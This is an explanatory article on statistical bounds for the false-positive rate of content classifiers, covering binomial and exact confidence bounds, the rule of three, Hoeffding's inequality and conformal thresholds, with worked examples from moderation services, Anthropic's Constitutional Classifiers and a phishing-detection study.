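# Finite-sample bounds on the false-positive rate of deployed content classifiers: what they guarantee and what they do not

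## Content classifiers, thresholds and error rates

A content classifier is a program that sorts messages, images or conversations as harmful or harmless under some policy. Email providers use classifiers to keep phishing out of inboxes, platforms use them to find posts that break their rules, and companies that run chatbots use them to screen users' messages and the model's replies. All of these classifiers sometimes flag harmless material. Statistical methods can bound how often that happens, using a limited number of labelled examples and without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. Most claims of a "guaranteed" false-positive rate refer to a bound of this kind.

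OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* describes a free screening service whose output is typical. For each text or image, the service returns thirteen numbers between 0 and 1, one per category of harm (harassment, self-harm, violence and so on), plus a yes-or-no field called "flagged". In the guide's example, a frame from a war film gets 0.86 for violence, which counts as a violation, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which does not. The developer then decides whether to block the content, send it to a human reviewer, or act against the account. OpenAI advises against treating the scores as an automatic blocking decision.

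Other systems do block automatically. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic guards its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses very little compute screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which uses more compute and evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt. If the second classifier flags the exchange, the system refuses the request.

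In each of these systems, the classifier gives a message a *score*, and a higher score means the message is more suspicious. The operator supplies a *threshold*, and the system flags any message whose score is strictly above it.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages and flags more harmless ones. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured this on emails. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose language model, for the probability that each email was phishing, and tried a series of thresholds on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails:

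| Legitimate emails flagged | Phishing and spam caught |
|---|---|
| 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.2% | 72.9% |
| 0.8% | 87.5% |
| 6.0% | 97.0% |

Moving the threshold selects a different row of the table but does not improve the classifier. The rows are far apart here because the model gave only 11 different scores to the whole collection, so there are few distinct thresholds to choose from.

Operators choose thresholds in different ways. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a balanced threshold, which maximises the share of harmful examples caught plus the share of harmless examples allowed, and a pessimistic one, based on the lowest score that any known harmful example received. The pessimistic threshold catches every known harmful example, but a new one may well score lower. Cunningham and colleagues mostly started from harmless examples, as bounds on false positives do, and set thresholds so that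 the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

### One table, several error rates

Suppose 10,000 messages pass through a classifier and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier catches 90 of those and also flags 99 harmless messages.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
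| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *prevalence*, the share of all messages that are harmful, is 1%. The other rates differ mainly in what goes underneath the fraction line.

| Quantity | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of harmless messages flagged | 99 / 9,900 | 1% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful messages not flagged | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Flag rate | share of all messages flagged | 189 / 10,000 | 1.89% |
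| Precision | share of flagged messages that are harmful | 90 / 189 | 47.6% |

The *detection rate*, which the literature often calls recall, is 100% minus the miss rate, so 90% here.

The "error rate" of this classifier could mean its false-positive rate (1%), its false-negative rate (10%), the share of all messages it flags (1.89%) or the share of its flags that are wrong (52.4%, which is 100% minus precision). It could also mean the overall share of wrong decisions, which is 109 in 10,000, or 1.09%. This last figure is perhaps the least useful, because a classifier that never flags anything would do better on it, getting only 100 of these messages wrong.

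Overall accuracy also does not show which kind of mistake a classifier tends to make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several language models as moderators on the same set of roughly 1,400 items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B was 54% accurate; it flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B was 68% accurate; it flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

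The confusion also appears in EU law, which requires messaging providers that scan for child sexual abuse material to report their errors. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) supplies the form. Under the heading "errors (false positives)", it defines the error rate as the number of flagged items that human reviewers reject divided by the number of flagged items, which is 100% minus precision. For the classifier in the table above, which has an FPR of 1%, the form would record an error rate of 52.4%.

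The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) shows that providers did not even use this definition consistently. Google reported 1.14% for 2023 because reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 files that its matching software had flagged. Meta divided the items and accounts it had restored by the items it had acted on, and reported 0.32%. LinkedIn divided reversals by appeals and reported 0%, although it had no appeals or reversals. None of these figures is an FPR, and nobody can convert Google's into one because Google did not submit the number of files it scanned. If it had scanned 100 million harmless files, 18 wrong flags would give an FPR of 0.000018%.

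The European Commission also reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That rate covers only contested decisions. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that many people whose harmless posts are removed never appeal, and that some groups are more inclined to appeal than others. Measuring precision and detection rate requires human judgement of a sample of the messages themselves.

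A less serious mistake is to treat the flag rate as the FPR. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in the background on a month of live traffic and found a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the same work, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The first rate is a share of all queries and the second a share of harmless ones, but the difference matters little here. False positives are only some of the flags, so the FPR can't exceed the flag rate divided by the harmless share of traffic. In the table, that limit is 1.89% / 0.99, or 1.91%, and the true FPR is 1%. When almost all traffic is harmless, a flag rate of 0.05% therefore implies an FPR of about 0.05% or less, though it implies nothing about the miss rate.

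### A measured rate is an estimate

The table treats its 10,000 messages as the entire population. An operator wants to know the error rates on future messages, but can only estimate them from a sample.

*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an FPR of 0.42% for a guardrail model, based on one flagged prompt among 238 harmless ones. A second flag would have doubled the rate. A classifier with a true FPR of 1% would flag at most one of 238 independently drawn harmless prompts about 31% of the time, so this sample is too small to distinguish a true FPR of 0.42% from one of 1%. Larger samples help, but slowly at such low rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on the predecessor of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000.

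Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader population of similar questions, according to the trade outlet Executive Gov. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guidance, lists failure to quantify uncertainty accurately among the common faults of benchmark reporting.

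The usual remedy is a margin of error, but the textbook version (plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) fails at the low rates that matter here. Applied to 1 in 238, it gives a range from −0.4% to 1.2%, and no rate can be negative. The formula relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit. A *finite-sample* bound holds at the actual sample size, whether that is 238 or 2,000.

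*Distribution-free* means that the bound holds whatever the distribution of the scores. Distribution-free methods use only counts and ranks, such as how many harmless examples scored above a given value. An operator could instead fit a bell curve to the scores of harmless messages and read off the score that only 1% of the curve exceeds. The accuracy of that result would depend on how well the curve fits in its far tail, where there are hardly any data to check it. The 11 distinct scores that Claude Sonnet 4 produced look nothing like a bell curve.

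Neither word rules out assumptions. The new messages must still resemble the old ones in a sense that statisticians call exchangeability, which roughly means that the order of the messages carries no information.

### Calibrated probabilities and controlled rates

Many scores look like probabilities, and it is tempting to think that a trustworthy probability would settle the matter. A score is a *calibrated probability* when it matches observed frequencies, so that among messages scored 0.9, nine in ten really are harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write the condition for a model's confidence $\hat{p}$ in whichever label $\hat{y}$ it assigns, with $y$ the true label:

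$$P(\hat{y}=y \mid \hat{p}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Liu and colleagues measured miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps between each bin's average confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by bin size. Among the nine guard models they tested, the smallest average gap was 14.4 percentage points on prompts and 11.4 on answers. The models tended to be overconfident. The study excluded commercial moderation services because their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities, so the war film's score of 0.86 does not necessarily mean an 86% chance.

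Even perfect calibration would not determine the FPR at a given threshold. Suppose 100 messages score 0.9, 90 of them harmful and 10 harmless, and another 9,900 messages, all harmless, score 0. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 flags 10 of the 9,910 harmless messages, an FPR of about 0.1%. If only 90 harmless messages scored 0 instead of 9,900, the scores would still be perfectly calibrated, but the same threshold would flag 10 of 100 harmless messages, an FPR of 10%.

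(An operator who somehow knew that the scores were perfectly calibrated on live traffic could work the FPR out, by adding up one minus the score over the flagged messages and dividing by the same sum over all messages. But calibration is itself something people estimate from a sample, so this only moves the uncertainty to another place.)

Conversely, an operator can improve calibration without changing any decisions. Hu applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the log-odds behind each probability by one constant. For the six general-purpose models in the benchmark, calibration error fell by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. Every label stayed the same, because the correction keeps the messages in order and leaves each probability on the same side of one half. A classifier can also separate harmful from harmless messages very well and still give poor probabilities. *Safety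 Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest guard models in its comparison, give less reliable confidence estimates than its own model.

Bista and colleagues tuned a threshold for Claude's scores on a validation set, aiming for an FPR of 1%, but the FPR on the test emails was 4.0%. They got the same result when they repeated the tuning after temperature scaling and after isotonic regression, which refits the scores with a rising step function. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance alone would hardly explain the rise from 1% to 4%. Ties are a likelier cause, because the scores took only 11 distinct values and a small change in the threshold can reclassify a whole block of emails. When they instead set the threshold by rank on a separate set of legitimate emails, the FPR was 0.8%, and the detection rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

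### 2,000 messages and a target of 1%

The set-up of that last experiment will serve as a running example. An operator has a classifier that will not change further, and 2,000 messages that reviewers have confirmed as harmless and that were not used in training. These messages are the *calibration set*. It needs only harmless messages because the FPR concerns no others. The highest FPR the operator will accept, the *target rate* α, is 1%.

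The obvious threshold is the 21st-highest of the 2,000 calibration scores. If no two scores are equal, exactly 20 messages, or 1%, score above it, so the operator meets the target on the calibration set. The false-positive rate on next month's messages could easily be 0.7% or 1.4%, even if nothing about the traffic has changed, because a different sample of 2,000 messages would have produced a different threshold.

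What does an operator promise by guaranteeing a false-positive rate of 1%, which messages does the promise cover, and under which conditions does it hold?

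## Bounding the false-positive rate of a threshold already fixed

A false-positive rate is easiest to bound when the operator fixed the threshold before looking at the test messages. Suppose the operator in the running example inherited a threshold from an earlier deployment and uses the 2,000 harmless messages only to test it. The classifier flags 10 of them, or 0.5%. The task is to work out how much higher the true FPR could be.

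### Why the number of false positives is binomial

With the classifier and the threshold both fixed, each harmless message either scores above the threshold or does not. Write p for the true FPR, which is the probability that a harmless message drawn at random from the traffic scores above it. If the n test messages are independent draws from that traffic, counting flags is like counting heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The number of false positives K then has a binomial distribution:

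$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The last two factors give the probability of one pattern of k flags and n − k passes, and the binomial coefficient counts the patterns. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) sets out the same model for a classifier's overall error rate. The number of flags has mean np and variance np(1 − p). With 2,000 messages and a true FPR of 1%, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is about 4.4. About 96% of such tests would produce between 12 and 29 flags.

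The distribution of K depends only on n and p, whether the scores follow a bell curve or take only 11 distinct values, so the resulting bound is distribution-free. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out that statisticians can often be sure the binomial describes their data accurately, whereas most continuous distributions are only approximations. That confidence depends on the messages being independent, and 2,000 messages from 50 users would not be.

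### The exact upper bound

The reasoning runs backwards from the count. For each candidate value of the true FPR, the binomial formula gives the probability of seeing 10 flags or fewer in 2,000 messages:

| Candidate true FPR | Probability of 10 flags or fewer |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 58% |
| 0.7% | 17% |
| 0.85% | 4.8% |
| 1.0% | 1.1% |

A true FPR of 0.7% could easily have produced this result. A true FPR of 1% would have produced so few flags only about once in a hundred tests. The operator picks a failure probability δ, here 5%, and rules out every candidate under which so low a count would have had a probability below δ. The highest surviving candidate is the upper bound:

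$$U(k,n,\delta)=\max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}\ \ge\ \delta\Big\}.$$

For k = 10 flags in n = 2,000 messages, the bound is 0.85%. Clopper and Pearson (1934) published the method, which also gives a lower limit, in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, with charts for reading off the limits. Software now computes the upper bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

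The bound has less than a 5% chance of falling below the true FPR. A count is "low" if, at the true FPR, the probability of that many flags or fewer is under 5%. The bound falls below the true FPR only when the observed count is low. If c is the largest low count, the probability of observing a low count is the probability of c flags or fewer, which is under 5% because c is low.

With a true FPR of 1% and 2,000 messages, the bound fails when the test produces 12 or fewer flags, which has a 3.8% chance of happening. This is slightly below the stated 5% because counts are whole numbers and no cut-off gives exactly 5%. As a result, the bound is slightly higher than it needs to be. The textbook formula can instead give a bound that is too low. For 10 flags in 2,000 messages, it gives an upper limit of 0.76%. If the true FPR were 0.05%, a test of 2,000 messages would produce no flags 37% of the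 time, and the formula would then give an upper limit of zero. Some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*.

The same bound is a standard result in machine learning. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, called it the test set bound and argued that researchers should change how they usually report results in order to use it. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) restates the theorem for any data distribution, any classifier and any sample size. Langford's version bounds the overall error rate, and it becomes a bound on the FPR when the test includes only harmless messages.

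For the operator with a target rate of 1%, a fixed threshold passes if it flags at most 12 of the 2,000 messages, or 0.6%, because its 95% upper bound is then below 1%. A classifier whose true FPR is 0.5%, half the target, would still fail this test about 21% of the time.

A small test supports only a loose bound on the false-positive rate. COGNIT-Guard's one flag in 238 is an observed rate of 0.4%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.0%.

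### No false positives, and the rule of three

When the classifier flags nothing, the sum has a single term, and the bound is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = δ:

$$U(0,n,\delta)=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

It takes 299 messages with no flags to bring the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate down to 1%. For n messages with no flags, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No flags in 2,000 messages gives a bound of about 0.15%.

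The rule also gives the number of harmless messages needed to support a claimed FPR. Certifying an FPR of at most 0.05% requires 5,990 harmless messages with none flagged. A classifier with a true FPR of 0.01%, a fifth of the claimed rate, would still flag at least one of the 5,990 about 45% of the time. To certify the same bound with one flag, the operator would have needed about 9,490 messages.

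The derivation assumes that the operator chose n in advance. Responding to that one flag by collecting another 3,500 messages and recalculating violates this assumption. If an operator keeps sampling until the bound looks good enough, each recalculation is another chance for an unrepresentative sample to produce a bound below the true false-positive rate, so the failure probability is no longer 5%.

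### Hoeffding's inequality and low rates

Papers on learning theory often use a simpler bound, Hoeffding's inequality. For the average of n independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, the inequality limits the chance that the observed average falls below the true one by t or more:

$$P(\hat p \le p-t)\le e^{-2nt^2},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad p\le \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here p̂ is the observed FPR. For 10 flags in 2,000 the added term is 2.7 percentage points, and the bound is 3.2%, nearly four times the exact one.

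The term that Hoeffding's formula adds depends only on n and δ, so it has to be large enough for the worst case, a false-positive rate of 50%, where each message contributes a variance of 0.25. At a rate of 0.5%, the variance is about 0.005, fifty times smaller, and observed rates cluster about seven times more tightly around the true one. A related bound, the relative-entropy form of Chernoff's bound, takes this into account and gives 0.99% on the same data.

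The gap widens as the target falls. To certify a rate r with no errors, the exact method needs about 3/r messages, while Hoeffding's needs about 1.5/r²:

| FPR to certify (95%) | Exact bound, no flags | Exact bound, one flag | Hoeffding, no flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | about 9,490 | about 6 million |

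Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for averages of values other than yes-or-no outcomes, such as the time a user loses to a false positive, capped at some maximum. For counts of flags at low rates, there is no good reason to prefer it to the exact bound.

### What 95% confidence means

Clopper and Pearson defined the confidence in their limits as the specified percentage of repeated samples in which those limits are correct. The 95% therefore describes the procedure. In any single test, the true FPR is fixed and either lies below the bound or doesn't.

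If 1,000 classifiers all have a true FPR of 1.1% and each is tested on its own 299 harmless messages, about 37 of them will flag nothing, and their operators will report, falsely, that the FPR is at most 1%. The other 963 operators will see at least one flag and report bounds of 1.6% or more, all of which are true. The procedure is right 96% of the time, as guaranteed, but it is wrong in every test with no flags, and those are the results most likely to be publicized.

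A probability statement about one particular classifier also requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. An operator who considered every FPR between 0% and 100% equally likely beforehand could say, after 10 flags in 2,000, that the true FPR has a 95% probability of being below 0.85%. This figure is almost identical to the exact bound, but it depends on a strange prior belief, since few people would consider an FPR of 60% as likely as one of 0.6%. In the example of the 1,000 classifiers, where every true rate is 1.1%, the same reasoning would give the wrong answer for all 37 clean results.

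Evaluators must also choose the confidence level, and whether to report only an upper bound or a two-sided interval, before they see the data. For 10 flags in 2,000, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% raises the one-sided upper bound from 0.85% to 1.00%. A two-sided 95% interval for the same result runs from 0.24% to 0.92%. Its upper end is higher than the one-sided 95% bound because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, warns against switching between the two after seeing the result. The site's author removed a special rule from the calculator in 2007 because it let coverage fall below 95% for some true rates.

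### The 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers*

The 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues, provides a figure to try this on. Its classifiers screen conversations with Claude for chemical-weapons content, and on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over the unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues later quoted this increase as a refusal rate and compared it with the 0.05% of queries that their own system flagged.

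A refusal rate for the guarded system would be higher, because it would include the requests that Claude refuses by itself. The classifiers' own flag rate may also be higher, because flagging a request that Claude would have refused anyway does not add to total refusals. On a separate set of 1,000 chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues reported that Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers could therefore have flagged anywhere from 3.4% to 7.0% of the questions.

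The comparison with 0.05% is even less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries on production traffic, so the change of design seems to account for little of the gap between 0.38% and 0.05%.

If Sharma and colleagues measured the 2025 increase as they did for the chemistry questions, by counting the conversations that the classifiers blocked and Claude had answered, the increase is a count of 19 in 5,000, and the exact 95% upper bound is 0.56%. Nearly all of this traffic was presumably harmless, so 0.56% is also roughly a bound on how often the classifiers block a harmless user whom Claude would have answered.

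Sharma and colleagues report uncertainty as error bars, computed with the normal approximation behind the textbook margin of error. Anthropic's announcement adds that the increase "was not statistically significant". That is hard to reconcile with the count of nineteen added refusals and none removed, which shows an increase clearly above zero. The exact two-sided interval for the increase runs from 0.23% to 0.59%.

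Anthropic could have found no significant increase in at least two ways. It may have compared the two refusal rates as if they came from separate sets of conversations. The 19 extra refusals would then be within chance variation if Claude alone refused about 0.8% of requests or more. That test would be needlessly weak, because both rates come from the same 5,000 conversations and most of the chance variation should cancel. Alternatively, each system may have generated fresh answers, so that Claude sometimes refused in one run and answered in the other. The net 19 could then be, say, 60 refusals gained and 41 lost, which is not significant at the 5% level. In that case the count isn't binomial, and the bound of 0.56% does not apply. Either way, the absence of a significant increase is weaker reassurance than an upper bound, because almost any increase is insignificant in a small enough sample.

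A bound also applies only to one classifier at one threshold. Volunteers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an Anthropic prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The 0.38% comes from later classifiers that cover only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the later method to the prototype's broader set of rules, they measured a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic, well above any bound the 0.38% could support.

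### When the threshold comes from the test data

In practice, the assumption that the threshold is already fixed is usually the first to fail, because people tend to choose the threshold on the same messages they then use to report the error rate.

For the Claude.ai sample, Sharma and colleagues largely avoided measuring false positives on the data they had used to set the thresholds. They tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers, one on users' inputs and one on Claude's outputs, and kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within set limits on false positives. They checked those limits on WildChat and OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, not on the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The chemistry questions, however, came from WildChat and may include conversations that had helped to set the thresholds. The search tends to select combinations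 that happened to do well on those conversations. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 4.5% for 34 blocked questions in 1,000, but if the sets overlap, the binomial argument no longer supports that bound.

Choosing a classifier by its test results can invalidate the bound. Suppose 20 versions of a classifier each have a true FPR of 1.1%, and each is tested on its own 299 messages. Any one version has a 3.7% chance of flagging nothing and so receiving a false bound of 1%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 53%, and an operator would deploy that version. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* states that a test bound can be used to evaluate a classifier but not to learn one. This restriction also applies to choosing a threshold, which is a small part of learning.

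The running example violates the assumption. Its threshold is the 21st-highest calibration score, so exactly 20 calibration scores exceed it (barring ties), however good or bad the classifier is. Because this count is not random, the binomial model does not apply to it.

One remedy is to split the data, choosing the threshold on 1,000 messages and testing it on the other 1,000. The binomial argument holds again, but the test is harder to pass because a 95% bound below 1% now requires at most 4 flags in 1,000, or 0.4%, compared with 0.6% on the full set. The other remedy is to set the threshold using all 2,000 messages and base the bound on how a new message's score ranks among theirs, instead of on a count of errors.

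## Setting a threshold by rank: the average guarantee

An operator who sets the threshold from the calibration scores can still bound the false-positive rate by working out where a new harmless message is likely to rank among the old ones. If the new message resembles the 2,000 calibration messages, it is no more likely than any of them to score near the top. It has a 1 in 2,001 chance of scoring highest and a chance of just under 1% of ranking in the top 20. This reasoning underlies *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed from the late 1990s.

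### Exchangeability

The resemblance has an exact definition. Random quantities $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ are *exchangeable* if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_m)\overset{d}{=}(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(m)})\quad\text{for every permutation }\sigma.$$

Any sequence of values is then exactly as probable as the same values in another order.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. For example, if we draw two balls without replacement from an urn holding one red ball and two white ones, the probability of red then white is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and the probability of white then red is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The order doesn't affect the probability, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the second ball cannot be red if the first was red, but has a probability of 1/2 of being red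 if the first was white.

Picking 2,001 messages at random from an archive of 50,000 harmless ones is the same kind of draw. Dependent quantities can also be exchangeable if their distribution is a mixture of exchangeable distributions, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) describe in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. If a supplier tosses a coin to decide whether to ship a strict or a lenient version of a classifier, one high score makes it more likely that the supplier shipped the strict version and that other scores will be high too, but the order of the scores still carries no information.

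The binomial bound on a fixed threshold assumed independent draws. The rank argument assumes only exchangeability, which can also fail, for instance when traffic changes after calibration.

### The rank argument

Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ the score of a new harmless message. For now, we assume that no two scores are equal.

1. Write the n + 1 scores on slips of paper and forget which message each came from.
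2. There are (n + 1)! ways to assign the slips to the messages. Exchangeability makes them all equally likely.
3. In n! of these assignments the new message gets the highest score, because the other n slips can go to the other n messages in any order. The probability is n!/(n + 1)!, which is 1/(n + 1). The same count applies to every other rank.
4. The new message is therefore among the m highest with probability m/(n + 1).

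The numbers on the slips played no part in the argument, so the result holds for any distribution of scores.

The obvious threshold in the running example was the 21st-highest calibration score. A new harmless message scores above that threshold when it ranks among the top 21 of all 2,001 messages, which has a probability of 21/2,001, or 1.05%, slightly over the target. The operator should instead use the 20th-highest score, which is the 1,981st smallest. Nineteen calibration messages score above it, and a new harmless message is flagged with probability 20/2,001, or 0.9995%.

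In general, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil,\qquad P\big(S_{n+1}>S_{(k)}\big)\le\alpha.$$

The brackets around the first expression mean rounding up, and $S_{(k)}$ is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. Without ties, the probability falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1), which is less than 0.05 percentage points with 2,000 calibration messages.

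This probability covers the random draw of both the calibration set and the new message. If a thousand operators each collected their own 2,000 messages and set a threshold by this rule, some thresholds would have a true FPR above 1% and others below it, with an average of about 0.9995%. This is an *average guarantee*, and it does not limit how far any one operator's FPR can be from that average. It applies to each future harmless message that is exchangeable with the calibration set, so among 100,000 such messages, the expected number of false positives is at most 1,000.

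The guarantee holds even for useless classifiers. A classifier that assigned scores at random would flag about 1% of harmless messages under this rule and about 1% of harmful ones.

The classifier must treat the calibration messages and new messages alike. If its developers had trained it on the calibration messages as examples of harmless content, it would probably give them unusually low scores. New harmless messages would then rank too high, and the system would flag too many of them. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, choosing between models on the calibration data also undermines the average guarantee. This is similar to how choosing by test results undermines the binomial bound. Bista and colleagues recommend first training the classifier, then tuning it on validation data, freezing it, calibrating it on separate legitimate examples, and only then deploying it. Any change to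 the model or its prompt requires scoring a fresh calibration set.

### Conformal p-values

The same rule can be written as a number for each message. The *conformal p-value* of a message with score s is

$$p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,S_i\ge s\}}{n+1},$$

where the symbol # counts the calibration scores at least as high as s. The system flags the message when p(s) ≤ α.

With 2,000 calibration messages and a target of 1%, this condition requires 1 plus the count to be at most 20.01, so at most 19 calibration scores can equal or exceed the new score. That happens exactly when the new score is strictly above the 20th-highest calibration score, so the p-value and the threshold always give the same decision.

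The 1 in the numerator counts the new message itself. Without it, a message that outscored the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, even though a harmless message scores that high once in 2,001 times.

A p-value of 0.25% means that only four of the 2,000 harmless messages scored at least as high as the message being tested. It is not the probability that this message is harmless, which also depends on how common harmful messages are and how often they score that high. A calibration set of harmless messages contains no information about either.

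A system can use p-values to attach several actions to a single score. In the email system proposed by Bista and colleagues, a p-value of 10% or less sends a message to an analyst, 1% or less sends it to a specialist, and 0.5% or less blocks it automatically. On average, then, at most 10% of legitimate emails trigger any of these actions, at most 1% go to a specialist or are blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked.

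### The smallest usable calibration set

With n calibration messages, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 98 messages, this is 1/99, or about 1.01%, so a system with a target of 1% can never flag anything. For 99 messages, it is exactly 1%, and the system flags only messages that score above the entire calibration set.

A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 messages, and 0.05% needs at least 1,999. The operator in the running example could therefore set a target of 0.05% by using the highest calibration score as the threshold. Certifying the same rate for a fixed threshold took 5,990 messages, none of them flagged.

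The rank rule needs fewer messages because it guarantees a bound only on the average FPR over calibration sets. When Bista and colleagues drew random calibration sets of 100 emails from their full set of 2,000, the FPR averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was also 0.6 percentage points. They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples.

### Ties

In practice, scores are often tied, which makes a new message's rank ambiguous. The p-value counts every tied calibration score as at least as high as the new one, so the new message gets the lowest rank in its tied group and is less likely to be flagged.

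The bound still holds when scores are tied. Suppose the operator broke all ties at random. The new harmless message would again be equally likely to take any of the 2,001 ranks. If it scores strictly above the 20th-highest calibration score, at most 19 calibration messages can score as high or higher, so it ranks in the top 20 however the ties are broken. The probability of flagging it is therefore still at most 20/2,001.

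When scores are tied, the actual FPR may be much lower than the target, and the system then misses more of the content it should flag. Suppose 15 of the 2,000 calibration messages score 0.95, another 30 score 0.9, and the rest score less. The 20th-highest score is 0.9, so the system flags only messages scoring above 0.9, which make up 0.75% of the calibration set. No other threshold gives a rate closer to 1% without exceeding it. If 25 messages had shared the top score of 0.95, the threshold would have been 0.95 and the system would have flagged none of the calibration messages.

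If the system flags messages that score *at or above* the threshold of 0.9, instead of strictly above it, it flags all 45 messages in the two groups, or 2.25%. With finely graded scores, the two conventions differ by about one message in 2,000.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average FPR falls below the target by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. For a classifier with a dozen possible scores, that probability is close to one, so the theorem sets no useful limit on the shortfall.

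### The ConformalGuard experiment

Bista and colleagues measured the rank rule's drawbacks in practice. They assembled 39,935 emails from four public collections and set aside 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration. They tested the rule on the same emails used for the earlier table of thresholds for Claude Sonnet 4.

They compared three scorers. One was BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they trained on 26,202 of the emails. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, received only a prompt. For each scorer, they set two thresholds with a target of 1%, a "raw" one tuned on validation data and another set by rank on the calibration set.

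| Scorer | Distinct scores | FPR, raw | FPR, by rank | Detection rate, raw | Detection rate, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The rank rule kept the false-positive rate below 1% for all three scorers. For BERT it made almost no difference. For GPT-4o it cut the rate to a tenth of the 1% target, but the system then missed 44% of the phishing and spam. Bista and colleagues call this operating point undeployable and would reject the scorer for that target.

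The shortage of distinct thresholds explains much of this pattern. GPT-4o's thresholds jumped from an FPR of 0.1% to one of 1.5%, so every target from 0.1% to 1% produced the same threshold and the same detection rate of 56.4%. BERT's FPR followed the target much more closely, at 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.6% for targets of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%.

Claude's thresholds had a similar gap, between 0.8% and 4.0%, so a raw threshold tuned for 1% should have given 0.8%. The treatment of ties would explain why it did not. Flagging emails at or above the 99th-percentile score would include the whole tied group, giving 4.0% for Claude and 1.5% for GPT-4o. Flagging only emails strictly above that score would give 0.8% and 0.1%, the same as the rank rule.

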